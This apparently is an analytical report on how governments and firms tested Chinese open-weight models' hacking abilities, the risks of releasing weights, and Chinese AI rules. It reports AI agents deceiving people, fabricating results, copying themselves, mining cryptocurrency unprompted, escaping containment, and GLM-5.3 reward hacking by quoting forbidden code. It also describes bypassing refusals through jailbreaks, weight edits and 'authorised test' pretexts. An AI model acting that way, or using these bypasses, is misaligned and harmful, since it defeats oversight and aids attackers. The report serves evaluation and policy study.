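CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, and it tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its own and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Kumari (2026) gives many of Anthropic's figures, along with CAISI's September estimate, in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns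 put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Irregular, which has also tested models for OpenAI, tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) and GLM-5.3 in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Tester | Model | Access | Tasks | Result |
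|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Not through Z.ai's own service | 70 short tasks, five attempts each | Level with American models from four months earlier |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Not through Z.ai's own service | A 32-step network attack, ten runs | Step 11 on average |
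| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | Before the weights were public | The same network attack, ten runs | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Probably weights | Several hacking benchmarks | About four months behind American models |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3 | Weights for at least some tests | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 working exploits, against 56 for Mythos Preview |
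| Irregular, October | GLM-5.3 | Released weights | 13 multi-stage attacks | Three completed at least once |
| Japan's institute, October | GLM-5.3 | Unclear from press reports | ExploitBench, 41 flaws, one attempt each | 8.34 of 16 points (52.1%) |

The results for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, agree well. Z.ai reported 54.4% and the Japanese institute measured 52.1%. CAISI's score was higher, at about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. The Japanese institute also confirmed the jump from GLM-5.2, which never gained control of the program under attack, while GLM-5.3 did so for eight of the 41 flaws.

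Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced one in 12% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. On this benchmark, a model that anyone can download performed about as well as one that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April. Anthropic had meanwhile developed Mythos 5, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models.

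Anthropic also has an internal test in which a model must take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash never did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. There were too few successes to show which of the top two is better, but the results suggest that GLM-5.3 was better at this than other Chinese models of the time.

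These benchmarks use known flaws, so Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for new ones. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Kumari reports that this took the model a day and required less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic told the browser's maintainer about the flaws.

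Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash without waiting for the large model's safety evaluation. Flash completed an easier but still alarming task when it used public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, to combine them into a working exploit. The work took eight hours, required 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This was the first clear sign that delaying Flash's release for safety reasons would have made sense too.

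### Why the gap differs from test to test

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was four months behind, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model six to seven months behind, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Officials of China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

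The estimate depends heavily on which tasks the tester includes and how it combines them. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. CAISI can then look for earlier American models with the same ability as a Chinese model and count the months between them.

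This method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at every kind of task. That assumption fits badly for a model like GLM-5.2, which was good at short tasks and poor at long ones. In the British tests, it matched Anthropic's four-months-older Opus 4.6 on short tasks such as finding a single flaw, but in the simulated network attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

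Irregular saw the same pattern when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model solved difficult short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks, although it often got through the first stages.

In a long attack, each step depends on the earlier ones, so small weaknesses add up. A model that had one try at each of 32 steps would complete the whole attack in about 72% of runs if it succeeded 99% of the time at each step, but in only 19% if it succeeded 95% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so they do better than this calculation suggests. AISI cautions that when a run stalls, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

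GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a result of 12 out of 12 for a leading closed model. The scenarios were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos Preview, so these results do not contradict the near tie that Anthropic measured. GLM-5.3 therefore seems further behind in running a whole attack than in building one exploit.

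Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds in 12% of its attempts has about a 32% chance of at least one success in three, if the attempts are independent. CAISI's best-of-three score and Irregular's count of scenarios completed "at least once" are therefore suited to measuring what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve, while Anthropic's share of successful attempts is more a measure of reliability.

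Public tests can also make a gap look smaller, because a model may have seen the solutions during training. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which the model could not have seen. PortBench may also be better at separating strong models, so exposure during training may not fully explain why the gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified.

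### How GLM-5.3 first scored 0.61 in Japan

The Japanese institute nearly made a serious error in its assessment of GLM-5.3. In the first run, the model scored 0.61 of 16 points, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute's staff then read the logs and found that, in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit, so any exploit it had written in those tasks earned no points.

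The institute changed three settings in the software around the model. Two affected whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose to 8.34. Because the institute changed all three at once, it does not know which one caused the increases.

A few weeks earlier, on 2 October, the institute had concluded from its tests of GLM-5.2 that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The first GLM-5.3 score would have led it to the same conclusion. As the institute itself points out, attackers can change the tools and settings for as long as they like, so a low score from one set-up is poor evidence that a model is harmless. AISI thinks its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no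 special effort to get the best performance out of them.

For the corrected results, the institute retested both GLM models but apparently not Opus 4.8, whose score of 5.22 points is unchanged from the 2 October report. GLM-5.3 has the highest score of the three, and 日本時事新聞 presents it as the strongest, but some of its lead over Opus 4.8 may come from the better settings used in the retest. CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.6% in Japan.

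High scores also need careful interpretation. ExploitBench runs Chrome's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally confines a web page, so taking control of the engine in this test doesn't show that a model could take control of a computer. The simulated company network in the British tests has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed the attack on this network in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access.

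### Whether the safeguards hold

SaferAI, a French non-profit, reported no refusals from GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, refusals depended on how the tester described the task. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a victim.

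A thief who doesn't reveal his purpose would therefore get the same help as a maintainer. Similarly, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the joint British and American test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

Anthropic tested whether users could get around GLM-5.3's refusals. The model refused a direct malicious request, and on two of three sets of harmful requests it refused more than 90%, which Tom's Hardware describes as on a par with Anthropic's models. But simple techniques got GLM-5.3 to cooperate in 64% of simulated cases as Z.ai released it, and in 100% after Anthropic altered the weights of a copy to remove the refusals. The altered copy refused 2–3% of requests in the same two sets and kept most of its general scientific ability. Other people had published similar copies within days of the release.

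Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks did not succeed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards switched on. The comparison is partly unequal because outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, so the result reflects the difference between a hosted and a downloaded model as well as the difference between the two companies' training. Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as lacking "meaningful safeguards" is about right for an attacker willing to alter the weights, but too harsh for a user who only prompts the model.

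CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered fewer than the other Chinese models did but many more than the American ones.

Some safeguards protect the user instead of the public. For example, an agent that reads someone's email should not obey instructions in a stranger's message. In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model eventually worked, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer of them than the American models but more than other open-weight models.

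### Whether the models follow instructions

Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original version of a file can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which takes much less skill than analysing unfamiliar code. No rule forbade this, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same, but such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in new software. Cutting off internet access does not solve the problem, because the code is already in the model's weights.

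In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking because the model got the expected answer by breaking a rule essential to the test. Quoting forbidden code is much less serious than attacking the wrong machine, and the tests do not measure how likely the model is to do that. Still, maintainers who rely on a written instruction to keep an agent inside a test copy have some reason to worry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise found that safety reminders and restrictions in an agent's instructions give only superficial protection.

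The published government assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no comparable test of how the models behave, so most of the other evidence comes from university experiments. In September, Reuters examined more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown by itself.

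The count covers only documented cases, so it can't show how often Chinese models misbehave. Many of the researchers designed their experiments to provoke failures, and some of the agents were not built by Chinese companies. Where researchers also tested American models, the results were much the same. In one experiment, scientists from Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and the security company 360 had agents compete for simulated contracts. At least one false claim appeared in 88% of the sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and in 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and results for the American models were similar.

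Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. Both Chinese and American agents guessed at answers, made up results or fabricated files instead of admitting that they could not finish. The researchers told Reuters that this differed from ordinary AI errors because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

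Two cases happened outside such experiments. According to its developers, ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, connected to an outside computer without instructions and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and that it had tightened access controls in response. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, called these "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

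### What the testers stand to gain

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its results. It also wants governments to test models as capable as GLM-5.3, and such testing could slow its open-weight rivals. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST.

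These interests favour different results. A company selling American models would like Chinese ones to look weak, while an official who wants tighter controls would like them to look dangerous. The interests make little difference to the findings on ability, because Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute measured similar scores for GLM-5.3, and Anthropic considers its own results broadly in line with CAISI's. Z.ai wants to look strong, but its score falls between the other two.

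The evidence on safeguards is more one-sided. The bypass rates of 64% to 100% come from Anthropic alone, and another tester using different requests would get different percentages. But AISI also met hardly any resistance when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, which supports the general finding that the safeguards are easy to bypass. Irregular's results on conduct also come from a single firm, but the Chinese university studies make them more credible.

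Results also depend on which copy of a model the tester used. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights and did not test Z.ai's own service, where request filters might have blocked some of the exploit tasks. Its safeguard results therefore apply to people who run the model themselves and may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's service. The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The testers used a hosted copy, and the hosting setup limited them to a few evaluations. Tests of a hosted model can miss what people could do with the downloaded weights, as well as any changes the developer makes before publishing them.

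Even two downloaded copies of the same model can perform differently if their weights are compressed differently. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 with each weight compressed to eight bits, because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own users. To check that the compression and settings had not weakened the model, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. Someone who compresses the model further to run it on cheaper hardware may get a weaker one.

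Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings, and neither Z.ai nor Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot answered questions about the September review. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. After an earlier incident led Z.ai to review its security, the company said it welcomed scrutiny. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they face incidents like those at American companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, was less sure, since Chinese incidents "might not be publicly reported".

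Chinese researchers have published much about how Chinese models behave, but they do not seem to have published independent hacking tests of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The closest is Moonshot's October comparison of GLM-5.3 with its own K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot, like Anthropic, was testing a competitor's model.

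## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

Hacking tests measure what a model can do, but not its marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. An attacker who already has an equally good tool gains little from a new one. Defenders' gains need the same comparison, because software maintainers who already have a good flaw-finding model also gain little from another.

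### How the baseline changes the verdict

Estimating the marginal risk of a release requires a baseline of what attackers would use without it. They might use existing open-weight models, hosted models, or skilled people with ordinary tools.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a hypothetical model, Lantern. Testers give Lantern 100 known flaws, including the false-length flaw in the image library. It builds working exploits for 30 of them, at $20 each.

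| Baseline | What attackers can do without Lantern | What Lantern adds |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing open-weight model | Exploit 26 of the same 30 flaws, unobserved and at a similar price | Four more exploits |
| Best hosted model | Exploit 60 flaws, including Lantern's 30, if they get past the safeguards | No new exploits, but no host can refuse a request or close an account |
| Skilled specialist with ordinary tools | Exploit 70 flaws, including Lantern's 30, at a week and $5,000 each | No new exploits, but much lower cost and more speed |

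The company could choose the first baseline and truthfully report that Lantern adds only four exploits. If the baseline is the hosted model, the number it adds depends on the host's safeguards. If the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, attackers get about six exploits from the hosted model, and Lantern adds at least 24. If attackers can easily get around the safeguards, Lantern mainly gives them privacy.

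Lantern can do nothing that the specialist couldn't already do, and the specialist is a realistic baseline for some attackers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that, even without models like Mythos, researchers can already find many of the flaws those models find. But the price of one exploit from the specialist would pay for 250 from Lantern. A spy agency that employs specialists could attack more targets, and a thief who could never afford one could build exploits for the first time.

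The thief gains much less if he already has the older open-weight model. The fairest baseline is therefore the best option each kind of attacker actually has, and a developer should say which attackers it is considering.

### What attackers have used so far

On 29 October 2026, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the firm also told a news site that the group had compromised about 140, including intrusions it inferred with moderate confidence.

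Vapor Panda used ARTEX, open-source software that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives the model a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides up the work. The group ran it mostly on DeepSeek's model, but also used a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese.

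The agents mostly used familiar techniques. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the operator attacking a Greek government body gave them authentication keys from a 2022 data export, and the victim had probably never replaced those keys. The agents used them to read mailboxes. The main change was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

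It is unclear whether DeepSeek's open weights made a difference. The group may have run models on its own hardware to save money and paid for subscriptions to others, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $2,100 at Alibaba's price of $1.50 per million for Qwen4-Max. A state-backed group could afford that for one valuable target, but using its own hardware might save a lot across 200 targets. Running an open-weight model on that hardware would also keep the group's requests out of a provider's logs.

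Other attackers clearly relied on hosted models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found ARTEX agents that spent about a month stealing customers' access keys for hosted models, then used those keys to pay for more attacks. The FBI said in a November alert that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated the ARTEX systems it examined. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the alert attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". A cheap, capable hosted model with weak refusals would attract attackers for the same reasons.

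The evidence from Taiwan is even less clear about the role of open weights. In early July, attackers mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. The Israeli firm Dream, which discovered the attack, said it was fully autonomous, but Taiwan's digital ministry said it combined conventional hacking with AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Dream wouldn't name a country or group, but the attackers wrote in the simplified Chinese script used in mainland China.

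TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls the attack "fully open source", but this is true only of the agent software, Hermes and OpenClaw. Dream could not identify the underlying model. Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the intrusion as an authorised test. They probably would not have needed this pretext if they had removed the model's refusals, so the model could have been a hosted one or an unaltered open-weight one.

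In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group posed as a cybersecurity firm and told Anthropic's Claude that it was doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of a cyberattack against about 30 targets, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The attackers didn't need open weights, but Anthropic could detect and disrupt the attack because it ran the model.

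These cases probably understate the importance of open weights, because attackers who run a model privately leave less evidence of which model they used. The security firm Flashpoint found that criminals now run custom language models with the guardrails removed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Removing a model's trained refusals in this way requires access to its weights.

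### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The clearest recorded benefit of open weights went to a defender. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions with hosted American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

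The open-weight model helped because it did not refuse the work and because the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems. A more permissive hosted model could also have done the work, but using it would have meant sending the credentials outside those systems. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it also wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted ones.

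The intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped containment, so open weights helped the defender and not the attacker. But Hugging Face needed a model that could read and sort attack commands, not one that could build new exploits. The case therefore better supports publishing a capable general model than one with the strongest possible hacking skills.

### The case for restraint

The argument for withholding the weights of a model that is good at hacking holds only if all four of its premises are true. Withholding the weights prevents no harm if releasing them wouldn't help attackers, or if delaying the release wouldn't stop them.

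1. **The model materially helps attackers.** The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Sceptics reply that skill still limits attackers. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in June that many AI-written exploits weren't very good and that few attackers could use AI to expand their operations massively, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. ARTEX has weakened this objection, since the FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. But attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper models. TeamT5 had seen no attack with the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks costs hackers too much to run. There is good evidence that AI helps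 attackers, but less that they benefit from each new advance in exploit-building.

2. **The developer cannot keep the safeguards in place.** For open weights this is a technical fact. The objection is that safeguards on hosted models fail too, as they did when attackers lied to Claude or stole other customers' keys. But a host gets further chances to stop an attacker after a refusal fails, because it can notice the pattern and close the account. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, also said that Western models' guardrails take much more effort to bypass. Hosted safeguards therefore raise the cost of an attack even when they don't prevent it.

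3. **Attackers move faster than patches.** Hackers linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours after someone published a demonstration of them, according to CrowdStrike (2026). One could object that those demonstrations came from people, and that no patch would have stopped Vapor Panda from using old keys. But a model that builds exploits can replace the published demonstration. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned public information about two known flaws into a working exploit for about $20. This premise is strong for attacks on software flaws and irrelevant to attacks with stolen passwords.

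4. **Withholding the weights denies attackers the ability for long enough to matter.** Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better defences. Open-weight models do catch up quickly. CAISI put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind American models in hacking. Still, four months is longer than the 90 days that Project Zero normally allows for a repair. The time is useful if defenders have the model from the start and if no other company publishes an equal in the meantime. A single developer can't guarantee the second condition, so this premise is much stronger for a restriction that all developers follow.

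### Z.ai's case for release

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that an open world "must also have an open shield", Axios reported. The company explicitly stated the first premise below. The other two complete the argument for publishing the weights instead of offering defenders a hosted service.

1. **Defenders without access to restricted American models need the tools.** The suspension of Fable 5 in June led customers to doubt the reliability of American AI, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). Trusted access is the obvious alternative. OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its scheme five days after the company published its account, as CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports. But that help came after the attack, and to a well-known company. The volunteers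 who maintain the image library might wait longer, and a government order could still cut them off. They would probably have to rent hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.3, which gives up some of the privacy, but they could choose among many hosts.

2. **The flaws exist regardless.** GLM-5.3 did not create the false-length flaw or any of the others in Z.ai's ledger. Moonshot makes a related point, that open-weight models let more organisations inspect older software that gets little attention, according to The Indian Express. But a flaw does no damage while nobody knows about it, and publishing the weights lets more people find it. The reply is that well-funded attackers are already searching, and that a repair lasts, while an exploit loses its value once users install the patch. This makes a good case for release in the long run. It is weaker for the first months, because 98% of the findings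 in the ledger were still under embargo shortly before the release.

3. **Others will soon publish equals.** In June, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie predicted that the company itself would probably have an open model to rival Fable by the end of the year. The trouble with this premise is that any developer could use it to excuse any release, and if all of them did, they would make the prediction come true. They also have a choice. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced the offensive abilities of their autumn models, as Ding and Anderson report. In this case, however, the prediction was right, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook GLM-5.3 at building exploits about ten weeks after Z.ai published its weights. Z.ai's release therefore gave attackers a lead of weeks rather than years, but a short lead can still do damage.

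The two sides disagree mainly about repair time. If maintainers fixed flaws about as fast as models found them, defenders would gain more from an open release because each repair is permanent. In 2026 maintainers were far slower, so a model that is much better at building exploits than earlier open-weight models probably helps attackers more at first. A model that mainly improves at reading attack logs or writing repairs is more favorable to defenders. Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders can use such abilities without waiting for anyone else to act.

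### Moonshot's "absolute frontier"

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk rule with a very high baseline, since the word "absolute" suggests that Moonshot compares its models with the best of any kind, including closed ones. Under that reading, Moonshot could publish weights equal to a model that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations without extending the frontier, even though people who lack access to Anthropic's model would gain a great deal.

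A stricter version would compare each release only with other open-weight models. K3.1 Pro would pass on Moonshot's internal test, where DeepSeek's model scored higher, but fail on ExploitBench, where it scored well above GLM-5.3, though not above the best closed models. The result therefore depends on which models and which test Moonshot chooses.

So far, Moonshot decides for itself whether to release a model's weights, and it has not published a test score at which it would withhold them. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, could make that decision more credibly. In July, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, they found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent frontier models. But a Chinese company may not want to give a US government agency a say over its releases, and even government testers may not see every model that a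 company keeps for itself.

Frontier models also keep improving. In the summer, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, while American frontier models averaged 76.2%, according to Forkast (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August, and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in October. The test conditions may have differed, but each model scored below the best American models of its time. A rule that restricted only models at the absolute frontier would allow all four, even though the score available to anyone with enough hardware tripled between GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro.

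A rule that compares each release with the latest open-weight model has a similar weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the rule allowed five extra points each time, ten releases could add 50 points without breaking it.

A fixed reference point would solve this problem. Moonshot could compare every new model with the open-weight models of early 2026. Or it could name an ability, such as carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended network, and withhold any model that has it until certain defences are in place. Such a limit would soon put the company at a disadvantage, because it would have to hold back models while its competitors published theirs. A limit that applied to every Chinese developer would remove that disadvantage within China, but voluntary promises can't guarantee that every developer would follow it.

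## What Chinese law requires of a model inside China

Only the state could impose a limit on every Chinese developer, and it has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Nearly all of these rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, not to companies that publish model weights. DeepSeek does both, so it must test its chatbot, file it with regulators and monitor it, but it has almost no duties for the weights that anyone can download.

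### Who counts as a provider

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other state bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, a company that offers such a service through an API is also a provider, even if it has no app of its own.

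Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) takes this to exclude research and internal use. A Chinese bank whose programmers run GLM-5.3 on the bank's own servers therefore has nothing to file under the Measures. The university team that searches the image library for flaws has nothing to file either, but it must still follow the 2021 vulnerability rules. The Measures also do not cover services offered only to customers abroad.

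The exemption also covers a developer's work on an unreleased model. When MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own systems during development, the Measures did not yet apply to the model. A company can build a model with strong hacking skills and use it internally for months before the Measures impose any duty.

### From assessment to filing number

The draft of April 2023 would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before opening a service to the public. The final text narrowed this duty (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 now applies only to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. A general chatbot that answers questions about current affairs clearly fits, but a tool that removes noise from photographs may not.

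A company with such a chatbot goes through these steps:

1. It assesses the model, the training data and its own safety measures. A national standard sets out how.
2. It makes two filings, which Yin and colleagues call "dual filing". One is for the algorithm and goes to the central CAC. The other is for the generative AI service and goes to the provincial office. The standard's 2024 predecessor, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told providers to hand in their assessment reports when they filed.
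3. Once the filing is complete, the CAC announces it. The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page.

The duties continue after launch. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities, Article 14 requires it to respond with measures such as a warning or suspension, keep records and report to the authorities. This would apply if the provider caught a thief asking its chatbot for a picture that takes over a computer. Article 14 is the closest the Measures come to addressing hacking, and it works only for a hosted model.

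By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 at the end of 2025. Providers therefore completed filings for almost 500 services in ten months, more than in all of 2025.

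### What the content tests measure

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so providers have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), with a note that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

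The tests check for 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others cover harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

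The provider must sample each source of training data and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". To test the model's answers, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider must update the questions at least once a month.

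Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including ordinary ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid every question about China. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and at most 5% of a sample from the second.

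The 90% requirement applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. A developer cannot pass just by filtering answers on its servers, so it has to train the model to give acceptable ones. People who download a model that passed therefore probably get much of its political caution as well.

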